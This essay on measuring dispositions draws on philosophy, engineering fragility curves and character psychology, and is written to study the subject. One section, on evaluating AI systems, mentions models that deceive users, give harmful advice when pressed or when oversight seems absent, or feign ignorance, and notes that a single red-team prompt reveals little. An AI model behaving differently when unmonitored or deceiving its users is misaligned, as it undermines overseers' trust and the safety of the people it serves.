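Storrs-Fox's rival account of fallible abilities also uses a proportion, but counts something different. The obvious measure of an ability's fallibility would be the proportion of attempts that fail. Jaster's success view is similar, with intentions in place of attempts. Storrs-Fox objects that some failures happen before the attempt.

Suppose Emma is certain to take a red sugar ball if she tries to, but sometimes gets distracted before she tries. Her ability is slightly fallible, but by the obvious measure it is infallible, because none of her attempts fail. Also requiring that she be able to try doesn't help, because she *is* able to try, just not infallibly.

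Storrs-Fox therefore asks how *fragile* a successful action was, meaning how easily it might not have happened. An action's fragility is the proportion of close possible situations in which the agent unintentionally fails to do it, leaving out any in which the agent deliberately doesn't do it. If Emma takes a ball in 95 of 100 close situations, gets distracted in 3 and decides against it in 2, the last 2 are left out and the fragility is 3/98, or about 3%.

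The fallibility of an ability is then the fragility of the *least* fragile action among the realistic possibilities. An average could count a gain in ability as a loss. Suppose a golfer can hole a short putt with an ordinary shot that has a fragility of 5%, and then learns a trick shot with a fragility of 80%. The average would rise from 5% to 42.5%, as if learning the second shot had made the golfer worse. On Storrs-Fox's account, the fallibility stays at 5%, and the golfer can now hole the putt more *flexibly*.

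So Storrs-Fox also separates reliability from range, although flexibility is more about different ways of doing something than about different circumstances. Unlike Kikkert's local control, fragility is a rate, so a few close failures only raise it. Fragility as a measure could also go wrong in a long text, because the translator's small fragilities would add up as small risks do.

The account fits trained behaviour less well. Storrs-Fox discusses single occasions, but if we extend the account to the ten settings, dog A's fallibility is 2%, because only its best settings count, and dog B's is 46%. A's failures in the park would appear only as a lack of flexibility. The account also leaves out deliberate failures, which makes sense for abilities but not for obedience. A professional golfer who misses a putt on purpose to cheer up a friend is no less able to hole it, but a dog that hears a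 command and ignores it because it would rather chase a squirrel is less obedient.

### Thermometers and competences

Philosophers of knowledge have used a similar distinction for decades. In 1973 David Armstrong compared a person who knows something without inferring it, for instance by looking, to a good thermometer. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is correct when the room is at 20°C, but nobody should trust it. With a good thermometer, the laws of nature connect the reading to the temperature, given how the instrument works and the conditions it is in. Armstrong proposed that knowledge requires the same kind of connection between a belief and the fact.

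A thermometer's accuracy is separate from its range. A clinical thermometer may be accurate to a tenth of a degree but cover only 35°C to 42°C, while a garden thermometer may be wrong by a degree or two but work from deep frost to a heatwave. A nurse needs accuracy and a gardener needs range, so it would make little sense to combine the two into a single score for how good a thermometer is.

Ernest Sosa applies this to people in his theory of knowledge, which explains knowledge through *competences*, dispositions to get things right in suitable conditions. Good eyesight, for example, is a disposition to judge shapes and colours correctly when things are close enough and the light is good. We can ask how often the judgments are correct in those conditions and how far the conditions extend. Two people may be equally accurate at noon even though only one can still tell a fox from a cat at dusk.

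The answer to the first of these questions depends on what we count as a failure. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter distinguishes two theories. On one, an ability is a disposition to do something if one tries. On the other, which she finds in Sosa and John Greco, it is a disposition to succeed if one does the thing at all. If we apply the second theory to belief, occasions on which the person forms no belief don't count. A cautious birdwatcher who sees 200 birds, names only 20 and gets all 20 right is then perfectly reliable over a very small range. The safety condition also leaves out cases where no belief is formed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, my belief that a car is coming can be safe even if I might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. With trained behaviour, not responding usually counts as a failure, as when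 a dog doesn't respond to the command to sit.

How finely to divide the conditions is a problem here too. Sosa warned against describing a way of forming beliefs so narrowly that it produces only one belief, since any true belief would then come from a perfectly reliable source. But a description as broad as "perception" mixes good judgments with bad ones. The encyclopedia's example is a person who looks at a pencil on a desk while walking slowly backwards. She knows the pencil is there when she is close, but from far enough away it is a blur and she is guessing. If looking from nearby and looking from a distance count as the same method, her errors from a distance seem to undermine her knowledge at the desk. Williamson avoids this by treating them as different bases for belief, so the distant errors don't count against what she knows up close. How far back she can go before she starts to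 guess is a separate question.

Sosa's theory also offers an alternative to local control. *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology* quotes his distinction between a belief's accuracy (it is true), adroitness (it shows competence) and aptness (it is true *because* of the competence). In the standard test case, a person looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The person has good eyesight, good light and a true belief, but would have formed a false one by glancing at the next building. The person seems to have exercised a competence despite the close failures if what matters is that competence explains the success. If the requirement is instead success in all the nearest scenarios, the answer depends on whether looking at a fake counts as one of them.

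### Replies from the single scale

A defender of the single scale can answer the examples of the surgeons and the learner driver in the same way as the two dogs, by specifying the cases. The learner driver has a very high success rate in the quiet street and a low one elsewhere.

The translator is not a decisive objection either. On a single scale, her ability to translate a sentence correctly has a rate of 99%, and her ability to produce a faultless text of 100 sentences has a rate of 37%. These figures are consistent and correctly reflect that long texts are harder. The defender of a single scale does have to give up Kikkert's assumption that exercising the ability for each part amounts to exercising it for the whole.

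That assumption is open to question. A basketball player who makes 90% of free throws has about a 0.5% chance of making 50 in a row. If it happens, it seems fair to say that each throw showed skill and that the streak also took luck. Someone who orders a translation also wants to know how likely it is to contain an error, and they can get that from the 37% but not from local control.

The die is more of a problem. If an 83% success rate seems too low to count as an ability, we can use a fair thousand-sided die and the aim of not rolling a one. The success rate is then 99.9%, far better than either surgeon's. The die-roller passes any cut-off that the surgeons pass, so no cut-off can explain why only the surgeons are exercising an ability.

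The defender could add a comparison with cases where the person is not trying. A surgeon who doesn't try to perform the operation never succeeds, whereas someone who rolls the die without caring about the result avoids a one just as often. The comparison also shows that the lazy dog that sits all day isn't obeying, since it sits just as often without a command. But the second number this comparison yields measures how much difference the attempt or the command makes, which is not what Kikkert's number measures. That difference can be large even when failure is close.

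A success rate doesn't show whether each success was secure in Kikkert's sense, which matters for credit and praise but less for predicting what a trained dog will do. For prediction, the argument for two dimensions rests mainly on the fact that strength and range can vary independently. Kittle nevertheless expects skill and range to go together in most cases, though not necessarily. He observes that a skilled tiddlywinks player will probably adapt to an unfamiliar mat more easily than an unskilled one. The more often skill and range go together, the less information a single score omits.

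## The view that only the whole response curve describes a disposition

Two dogs can match in both strength and robustness and still behave very differently. Suppose dogs C and D each sit on command 98% of the time in the training room and four other settings, and 10% of the time in five more. Both have a strength of 98%, and they are equally robust at every required level. But C's four other good settings are rooms in its owner's house, while D's are the park, the beach, the street and the kerb. Strength and robustness don't measure this difference, which matters to anyone who plans to let one of the dogs off the lead.

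On a third view, only the whole response curve fully describes a disposition, and averages, strength and robustness are summaries that people calculate from it for particular purposes. This view fits Vetter's argument that fragility corresponds to infinitely many conditionals, because a curve can represent any number of them.

### Reliability and robustness in engineering

Engineers define reliability relative to conditions. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the "probability of performing as required" over a period of time "under given conditions", which include stress levels, the environment, maintenance and how people operate the item. The software vendor Squoring quotes a similar definition, with "stated conditions", from a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary.

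Robustness concerns more difficult conditions. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference guide for systems engineers, quotes a 2010 definition from the same three bodies, in which a robust system works correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". *Robustness*, from the American research organisation MITRE, refers instead to "unexpected situations". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an ISO/IEC definition in which a robust system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances".

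Reliability in this sense is close to strength, but it covers a period of time, so it also includes some persistence. Robustness means roughly what it did in the case of the dogs, though its definitions differ. A dog that obeys in ten quiet rooms and ignores its owner on a busy street copes with variety but not with stress. A system can also maintain its level of performance when that level is low, so Dog B, with its 54% in every setting, is perfectly robust by NIST's definition.

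A reliability figure means little without the conditions it applies to. According to a footnote to the software definition, the probability of failure depends on a program's inputs as well as its faults, because the inputs determine whether the faults are encountered. For example, a payroll program that mishandles 29 February contains the same fault every day but may run perfectly for almost four years. A system therefore has a reliability for each set of conditions, and a list of them all would be a response curve.

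### Fragility curves

Earthquake engineers draw this list as a continuous line. Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, describes a *fragility function* as the probability that a building collapses, or suffers some other stated degree of damage, given the intensity of the shaking. Engineers often measure intensity as an acceleration in units of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object. The usual formula is

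P(damage | shaking x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β).

Here θ is the *median*, the shaking at which the building has a 50% chance of damage, and β is the *dispersion*, which determines how gradually the chance rises. The natural logarithm is written ln. Φ converts the result into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve below it, so Φ(0) is 50%.

Suppose two buildings both have a median of 0.6 g, but the first has a dispersion of 0.2 and the second has a dispersion of 0.6. At 0.6 g the logarithm is zero, so each has a 50% chance of damage. At 0.3 g the logarithm is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. Dividing this by the dispersion gives −3.47 for the first building and −1.16 for the second. The chance of damage is therefore Φ(−3.47), or about 0.03%, for the first and Φ(−1.16), or about 12%, for the second. Damage at 0.3 g is more than 400 times as likely in the second building as in the first.

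| Shaking | Chance of damage, β = 0.2 | Chance of damage, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 0.03% | 12% |
| 0.45 g | 8% | 32% |
| 0.6 g | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 g | 98% | 75% |
| 1.2 g | 99.97% | 88% |

The building with the larger dispersion is more likely to suffer damage below 0.6 g and less likely above it, so neither building is simply more fragile. Vetter's vases can be ranked because Meissen's curve is never below Ming's. When two curves cross, anyone comparing the objects has to say which part of the range matters.

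Engineers seldom have enough collapsed buildings to estimate the curve by counting, so they often use computer models. In one method that Baker describes, they apply the record of a real earthquake to the model and scale it up until the model collapses, then repeat this with other records. Suppose three records cause collapse at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 g. The average of the logarithms of these values corresponds to 0.6 g, which is the estimate of θ. The standard deviation of the logarithms is about 0.41, which is the estimate of β. A real analysis needs many more records. Baker warns that a moderate earthquake scaled up to an extreme intensity may not resemble a real extreme earthquake.

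The three records produce different results because earthquakes of the same measured intensity can put different demands on a building. The dispersion therefore partly reflects whatever the intensity measure leaves out. If engineers also accounted for how long the shaking lasted, for example, some of the apparent randomness might disappear.

If the curve has the shape that the formula assumes, two numbers, θ and β, determine it, so someone who prefers two dimensions could object that the whole curve adds nothing. Baker notes that this assumption has proved reasonable in a number of cases but that engineers are free to use another. *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations* (2017) presents curves estimated without assuming a shape. The two numbers are convenient in practice. The earthquake-modelling software documented in OpenQuake's *Fragility Models* comes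 with tables that give a median and a dispersion for each class of building at each of four levels of damage.

Two numbers can replace a response curve only when there is good reason to expect the curve to have a particular shape. Shaking can be ordered from weak to strong, and stronger shaking generally does more damage, but the ten settings in which a dog hears "sit" have no such order. Dog A sits 98% of the time in the training room and 10% of the time in the park, and no formula predicts from those figures what it will do on a beach.

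### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

Psychologists have argued about the shape of human character for about a century. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed nobody could catch them. In some tests the children marked their own papers with an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied the original answers. In others they reported their own scores in athletic events, or shut their eyes and tried a puzzle that hardly anyone could solve without peeping.

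The children's honesty in one test only weakly predicted their honesty in another, which is evidence against honesty being a single robust trait. The correlation between any two situations was only about 0.20, according to *Moral Character* (2025), a review of the psychological research. (A correlation of 0 means that one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest on the first.

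Studies of other traits gave similar results. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes how Theodore Newcomb recorded the behaviour of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to measure how extraverted they were. The average correlation between their behaviour in different situations was about 0.14.

Pooling several tests makes people look much more consistent, because the peculiarities of single tests partly cancel out. If every pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the correlation between the totals of two separate sets of *k* tests:

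kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With *r* = 0.20 and nine tests in each set, the result is 1.8/2.6, or about 0.69. A child who does well on one set of nine will probably do well on the other. On the same assumptions, however, the total of nine tests correlates with a single further test at only about 0.37, and no number of tests could raise this above 0.45. A pooled score therefore predicts a child's average honesty much better than it predicts what the child will do on a particular occasion.

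Correlations between people also don't measure robustness directly. They show whether the same children are the most honest in different situations. If every child were honest about 95% of the time everywhere, honesty would be very robust, yet the correlations could be close to zero because the children would hardly differ from one another. If every child cheated more in one test than in another, and by the same amount, the correlations could be high even though their honesty varied between tests.

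### Local traits

Doris (1998) argues from results like these, in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, that most people lack virtues in Aristotle's sense, meaning robust traits that persist even when the situation makes it hard to act well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* notes that we wouldn't ordinarily call someone honest who tells the truth to friends but consistently lies to parents and teachers.

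Doris opens with an experiment by Isen and Levin in which someone drops a folder of papers in front of a person leaving a phone booth. The researchers had left a dime in the coin slot for some callers. Of the 16 who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who found none. A trivial piece of luck seems to have raised the rate of helping from 4% to 88%.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved only 41 people and psychologists who repeated it later in the 1970s did not find the effect. The researchers also saw each person only once, so the result could show that a dime matters on average but not how any one person's behaviour varies. The decades of low correlations are better support for Doris's case.

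Doris thinks people do have dispositions, but that these are *local* traits, which are stable but tied to particular situations. A person might reliably help after finding a dime and reliably not help otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* stresses that neither Doris nor Gilbert Harman, who made a similar argument, denied that people behave consistently over time in the same kind of situation. A reasonably complete inventory of someone's local traits amounts to a response curve, and Doris says such an inventory would tell us a lot about how that person will behave.

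He also explains why people seem more consistent than they are. Most of us see our friends and colleagues in only a few similar situations, so their behaviour looks regular even if it would change elsewhere. For the same reason, the owner of dog C, who only calls it at home, would be wrong to describe it as obedient.

Newer studies give some support to broader traits. The review *Moral Character* describes a study in which college students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. Their average behaviour in one half of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 with their average in the other half. Researchers in another study rated recorded snippets of people's speech instead of relying on self-reports. They found correlations above 0.47 for behaviours such as showing empathy and blaming others. *Moral Character* concludes that "radical skepticism" about moral traits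 is "not well supported".

That seems right about radical scepticism, but the figures are high partly because they pool behaviour across situations. A student's mix of lectures, meals and time with friends changes little from week to week, so someone who behaves very differently in each situation could still have similar weekly averages. The studies show that people differ in lasting ways, but not that a student who is honest with friends is also honest in an exam, which is what Doris doubts.

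### Stable patterns of variation

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, had already drawn a more positive conclusion from the same low correlations. They thought that some of the variation between situations, which many psychologists averaged away as measurement error, was part of a person's character. Someone might be friendly if a colleague asks for help and hostile if a colleague criticises their work. If this pattern recurs, it is as much a fact about the person as their average friendliness.

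The evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five situations: when another child teased, provoked or threatened the child; when another child approached in a friendly way; when an adult praised the child; when an adult warned them; and when an adult gave them "time out" from an activity.

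Almost everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers then expressed each child's aggression as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that situation. This removed the general effect of the situation and left only how the child differed from the others. If the remaining variation were just noise, a child's pattern in one sample of occasions should, on average, have been unrelated to the same child's pattern in another.

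Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. The pattern was nearly the same in both samples, with a correlation of 0.89. For Child 28 the correlation was 0.49. A correlation based on five situations can easily be that high by chance, so one child's correlation is weak evidence. Mischel also reports stable patterns across the group as a whole, which is stronger evidence. The camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, but Mischel cites other studies that suggest such patterns are common.

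These patterns can distinguish people who have the same average. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows two children from the camp who were similar in overall verbal aggression but became aggressive in very different situations. Mischel imagines one person who is aggressive towards those he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and another who does the reverse. An employer who knew only their average aggression could not tell which of them to make a manager.

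Mischel and Shoda consider averages useful and compare them to climate. It helps to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would forecast tomorrow's weather badly and learn little about what causes it.

An earlier study that Mischel describes may explain why people believe in broad traits. He and a colleague, Peake, observed the conscientiousness of college students in places such as the classroom, dormitory and library. Over the term, each student tended to behave the same way in similar situations but differently in different ones. The students' sense of their own consistency was closely related to how stable they were *within* a type of situation and unrelated to how much they varied *between* types.

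Doris and Mischel therefore agree on much of the evidence but ask different questions about it. Doris asks whether most people deserve to be called "honest" in the demanding sense, and low robustness is a good reason to doubt that they do. Mischel and Shoda ask whether a person has a stable character at all, which is possible even if that character produces honesty in one place and dishonesty in another.

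Mischel and Shoda also divide up situations differently, using features that occur in many places. A disposition to help after finding a dime in a phone booth only helps predict behaviour in phone booths. To find more general features, they asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the qualifications people added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these concerned whether the interaction was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or a child. A curve over such features can predict behaviour in new places, because a child may be teased in a dining hall, a workshop or a playground.

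### Capabilities and propensities of AI systems

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, apply the same approach to AI. They argue that when people say a system can do mathematics, or that it tends to deceive its users, they are describing dispositions. To measure one is to find the function

p(v | π, θ),

where *v* is the behaviour, π stands for the properties of the context and θ for the relevant properties of the system. (This θ has nothing to do with the median of a fragility curve.) For a given system, this is a response curve, with the eliciting condition and the circumstances both included in π.

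The paper distinguishes two kinds of disposition by which features of the context affect them. *Capabilities* vary with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. *Propensities* vary with incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification for a harmful request or whether anyone seems to be monitoring the system. For a dog responding to commands, distance from its owner is mostly a demand, because it makes the commands harder to hear, while a squirrel is an incentive to do something else.

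One feature can belong to both kinds. An urgent request might leave a system less time to work out an answer and put more pressure on it to comply. The probability alone would not show which of these had changed the behaviour, so the researcher would have to vary the time and the pressure separately. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there may be other useful ways to divide the context.

Their main target is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with a single overall score. They discuss a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems and a system that solves 62.5% of them. To show why this score should not be treated as a measurement of mathematical ability, they imagine people without thermometers who want to know how hot a cup of tea is. These people dip eight objects into the tea, including chocolate and their own hands, and record whether the chocolate melts and whether anyone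 flinches. Five of the eight react, so they announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the figure also depends on which objects they happened to have.

Tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour have a different weakness. If a tester finds one elaborate prompt that makes a system give dangerous advice, the curve is above zero at that point. But the tester still doesn't know whether the system would give the same advice in response to many ordinary requests or only to that prompt.

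Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their proposal with arithmetic. The behaviour is giving the correct final answer, and the hypothesis is that success depends on the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the problem involves. Researchers would vary these and record how often the system is right. The paper reports no data, but invented figures show what such a test could add. Suppose that two systems each answer equal numbers of four kinds of problem:

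| Kind of problem | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Short numbers, few steps | 100% | 100% |
| Short numbers, many steps | 100% | 50% |
| Long numbers, few steps | 50% | 100% |
| Long numbers, many steps | 50% | 50% |
| Overall score | 75% | 75% |

P and Q have the same overall score, but P does worse with long numbers and Q does worse with many steps. Q is therefore the better choice for adding two very long numbers, and P is better for a long chain of small sums.

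The paper's other illustration concerns honesty under pressure. Researchers would vary how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of oversight. They would record whether the system gives advice it is not supposed to give. This is an odd measure of honesty, because it doesn't distinguish a truthful refusal from one in which the system pretends not to know the answer. The example better illustrates compliance with rules.

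The curves for capabilities and propensities probably differ in shape. Success at arithmetic should fall as problems get harder, but a propensity may not change in one steady direction, since the same incentive can push behaviour either way and, according to the paper, too much honesty can be as unsafe as too little. If so, we could infer less about the rest of the curve from a few measurements of a propensity than from a few measurements of a capability.

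Voudouris and colleagues also insist that researchers specify which system they are measuring. A language model can behave very differently on its own than inside a product with content filters. They compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box, where it matters whether one is asking about the glass alone or the glass and box together.

### Curves over unknown variables

The obvious objection is that nobody can draw a response curve without knowing which variables belong on its axes. Voudouris and colleagues admit that no mature theory identifies what makes a mathematical problem hard for a language model or which cues lead one to deceive. Even with a list of plausible variables, there are soon too many combinations to test. Ten variables with five levels each produce 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, and each needs repeated trials to estimate a probability.

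One way around this is to let the results define the scale. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the probability of success is

exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b)),

where *a* is ability and *b* is difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and if ability is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

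This is a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against difficulty, much like a fragility curve. But an engineer can measure shaking without checking whether any buildings fell, whereas *b* is high because many systems got the question wrong. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular, that it doesn't explain why a question is hard, and that the estimates can shift when researchers add other systems to the comparison. They require researchers to define the variables before testing the system, much as Mischel and Shoda chose their five situations before comparing the children's patterns. They don't object to the models themselves, which psychologists often combine with a theory of what makes a task difficult.

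They reply that finding the variables is the scientific work still to be done. Early thermometer makers had mistaken theories of heat, yet they made progress because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. This is a reasonable research plan, but it offers little to someone who has to decide about a system this year.

A better reply is that a curve can be useful even if it omits most of the variables. The fragility curve has a single variable, and everything else about the earthquake contributes to the dispersion. But each point on such a curve is an average over the omitted variables. If a squirrel at the window always makes dog A lapse in the training room, and nothing else does, its 98% there is an average of 100% without a squirrel and 0% with one, and the figure will fall if squirrels appear more often.

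Any curve that someone can actually draw is already a summary, which weakens the claim that only the *whole* curve describes a disposition. If we kept adding variables until nothing was left to chance, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the curve would become a list of all the possible cases in which the dog does or doesn't sit. Manley and Wasserman's proportional analysis starts from such a list. The practical choice is therefore how much of the list's detail to keep.

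### Turning a curve into a decision

Decisions usually need a summary as well as the curve. A dog's owner has to decide whether to let it off the lead, and a city has to decide whether to approve a building. Defenders of the curve accept this, and Voudouris and colleagues allow a measurement to be a threshold, such as the highest number of arithmetic steps at which a system still has a high chance of success. This threshold is a form of robustness at a stated level.

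Engineers produce their summary by combining the fragility curve with a *hazard curve*, which describes how often shaking of each intensity occurs at a site. The result, as Baker explains, is the average yearly rate at which the building would collapse. For a simplified example, take the two buildings with a median of 0.6 g and let the curve give the chance of collapse. Suppose the site has shaking of 0.3 g once in 50 years, 0.6 g once in 500 years and 1.2 g once in 5,000 years, and nothing else. The yearly rate for the building with a dispersion of 0.2 is

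(1/50 × 0.0003) + (1/500 × 0.5) + (1/5,000 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.0012,

or about one collapse in 830 years. For the building with a dispersion of 0.6, the corresponding sum is about 0.0037, or one collapse in about 270 years. Most of the difference comes from the weakest and most frequent earthquakes.

This single number is a weighted average, like a score on a single scale. Starting from the curve lets the engineer change the weights, which come from the site, without testing the building again. For a quieter site, the engineer uses the same curve with a different hazard curve. An owner who cares only about surviving the rare 1.2 g earthquake can ignore the average and choose the building with the larger dispersion, which has a 12% chance of standing instead of 0.03%. The owner could not make that choice from the yearly rates alone.

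The more varied the uses of a response curve will be, the more of it is worth keeping. If a dog will only hear "sit" in one kitchen, it is enough to know the strength of its disposition there. An owner whose list of settings and requirement of 90% are both fixed can manage with strength and robustness. A company that releases a language model to millions of people doesn't know in advance which circumstances will matter most, so it has more reason to record how the model's behaviour varies across them and decide later how much weight to give each one.

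## Blocked or absent: how to read a failure in new circumstances

A response curve records how often a dog sits in each setting, but not why it fails in some of them. Suppose a dog sits on command at home but ignores the command in a park. Perhaps the dog still has the disposition and something in the park blocks it, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Or perhaps the dog's disposition never covered the park. In the first case the failure doesn't count against the disposition, but in the second it shows where the disposition stops, which is what a measure of robustness is supposed to find.

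Dog A exceeds the 90% level in five of its ten settings. If its owner decides that something masks the disposition in the other five and excludes them, the share rises to five out of five. The disposition then counts as perfectly robust, although the dog behaves as before. The owner's judgment also affects what to do next, since the owner should remove the obstacle if the disposition is blocked but train the dog more if it is absent.

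### Narrowing the disposition

Choi and Gundersen say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, and they would treat the dog in the same way. In the park, the dog is not disposed to sit when told, but it is disposed to sit when told if no obstacle is present. On this view, nothing ever blocks the simpler disposition to sit when told, so every failure counts as evidence that the dog lacks it.

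Kittle (2015), in *Powers Opposed and Intrinsic Finks*, gives a different reason for building circumstances into a disposition. He imagines Ally, a metallurgist who works at temperatures below −250°C and sorts metal rods by whether they break when dropped from about 1.5 metres. At home she sorts her kitchenware by the same test, and a rod from the "breaks" pile in the laboratory would go on the "doesn't break" pile in her kitchen. She is ascribing a different disposition at home, so she hasn't contradicted herself, and the rod still has the disposition she found in the laboratory. Kittle therefore holds that a full description of a disposition, like that of an ability, must state the circumstances.

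If he is right, some disputes about the dog are easy to settle. The dog is disposed to sit when told to in a kitchen and not disposed to sit when told to in a park, and both statements are true wherever the dog is. But they only redescribe the response curve, so the owner can't use them to work out whether the park contains an obstacle.

### What the packed glass keeps

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis looks instead at the thing's intrinsic properties. He calls a property of a glass a *causal basis* for its fragility if the property and a blow would together cause the glass to break. On his analysis, roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the eliciting condition occurred and the thing kept the property for long enough, the two would together cause the manifestation. Lewis shows why the property has to be intrinsic with the example of Willie, a weak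 pacifist whose very big brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. Lewis says that the disposition responsible for this harm belongs to the brother. Likewise, if a dog "sits" only because its owner presses down on its back, the disposition responsible belongs to the owner.

As Vetter says in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, a glass packed in styrofoam keeps the causal basis of its fragility, which is a good reason to say that the glass is still fragile, even if the system of glass and styrofoam is not.

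Lewis's analysis alone does not deal with masks, since a glass struck inside its packing keeps the relevant property and still doesn't break, so he was content to add the absence of packing to the eliciting condition. He discusses the same choice for poisons. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition, or that it is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. The same people survive on either description, and Lewis suspects that the difference may be only one between "styles of book-keeping".

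That suspicion is more plausible for poisons than for dogs, because chemists already know what an antidote interferes with, whereas we don't know whether the dog has any disposition for the park to interfere with. Lewis's principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions doesn't help much. A dog changes very little inside when it walks into the park, so by that principle it keeps the same dispositions. But it would also keep a disposition to sit *only in kitchens*. The principle therefore counts against saying that the park removed the disposition, but it doesn't show whether the disposition ever extended beyond kitchens.

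The principle also has exceptions. A key can lose its disposition to open a particular door when someone changes the lock, though the key itself stays the same. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick gives weight, visibility and vulnerability as further examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that some dispositions are extrinsic. Obedience can be extrinsic too. If a dog obeys only Anna and she sells it, it is no longer disposed to obey its owner.

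### Obstacles inside the dog

The packing is outside the glass, but the dog's obstacle in the park may be its own urge to chase squirrels. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside a thing can mask one of its dispositions. Randolph Clarke thinks it can. He recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. On his view, he had the power to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked it.

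Choi replies that this way of talking leads to absurd results. Aluminium would be disposed to rust, but its surface layer of oxide would mask the disposition. A healthy bird would be disposed to fall out of the sky, but its ability to fly would mask that disposition.

Kittle tries to explain why the football example sounds acceptable and the bird example does not. He argues that a thing can have two opposed dispositions in the same circumstances, provided that they don't both require a high success rate. If a bird has to fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall unless falling in 10% of cases is enough. But even good players rarely score, so a boy might count as disposed to score if he does so on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he does that on 20%. He can have both dispositions, and the second can then interfere with the first.

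This limits when we can blame the squirrel for the dog's failure to sit. If a dog in the park sits on 60% of commands and runs off on 30%, it is reasonable to say that it is disposed to sit there and that its urge to chase sometimes stops it. If it sits on only 10% and runs off on 90%, saying that it is disposed to sit there is much like saying that the bird is disposed to fall.

### Counting only normal circumstances

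Another approach is to disregard failures in abnormal circumstances. The philosopher John Greco says that missing a fastball in the dark or with sand in your eyes doesn't count against your ability to hit fastballs. Abilities of this kind, which he uses to explain knowledge, are always relative to an environment. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Achieving Knowledge* describes his example of a skilled person, the baseball player Derek Jeter, who gets a hit more often than most professionals under the right sort of conditions.

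Kikkert uses normality to defend her requirement of local control, which says that someone exercises an ability only if they would also succeed in all the very nearest scenarios. In a proposed counterexample, Artemis aims at a practice target and hits it. She doesn't know that her brother Apollo has used magic to protect every other target with a force field that stops arrows. She could easily have aimed at one of those and failed, yet her hit seems to show her skill.

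Kikkert answers that the relevant scenarios are those at least as normal for the task as the actual one, so we have to specify the task first. If the task is hitting targets in bewitched surroundings, scenarios with force fields are as normal as the actual one, and Artemis has not exercised that ability. If the task is just hitting targets, only scenarios with ordinary targets count, and she has exercised the ability. Similarly, someone who can swim a mile in very cold water still gets credit for it, even if she would have failed in extremely high waves.

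Normality can mean several things, however. Squirrels are common in parks, so a park with a squirrel is statistically normal. An owner who wants a calm companion for the garden may still regard squirrels as a nuisance outside the task, but someone training a guide dog can't treat traffic that way. Whoever defines the ability's purpose therefore plays a large part in deciding what counts as normal. This is fine as long as they define the purpose before looking at the results.

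If people decide which conditions count as normal only after a failure, they can excuse any failure as abnormal. Critics of conditional analyses have long made this complaint about the phrase "under standard conditions". If "standard" just means that nothing prevents the glass from breaking, then the claim that it would break under standard conditions is trivial. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* makes this objection to both Choi and Gundersen. Gundersen appeals to "standard, or better, sufficiently nearby environments" and admits that it is hard to say which these are. If he leaves them unspecified, nobody can tell whether the conditional is true, but if he specifies them as the ones in which nothing stops a fragile thing from breaking, the analysis is circular.

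The circularity matters most to someone trying to define fragility. A dog's owner has a more modest aim and can list circumstances such as parks, streets and kitchens without mentioning obedience. It also helps to ask whether a circumstance would stop everyone who has the ability. No batter can hit in the dark, but it is mainly weaker batters who miss a fast pitch. If other trained dogs sit despite a squirrel, the squirrel is more like the fast pitch.

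Every excuse also narrows the claim. Saying that an archer "can hit ordinary targets" doesn't cover bewitched ones, and an owner who discounts all five settings where dog A did badly can make a claim only about the other five. A score of five out of five is misleading only if someone forgets that the excluded settings still exist.

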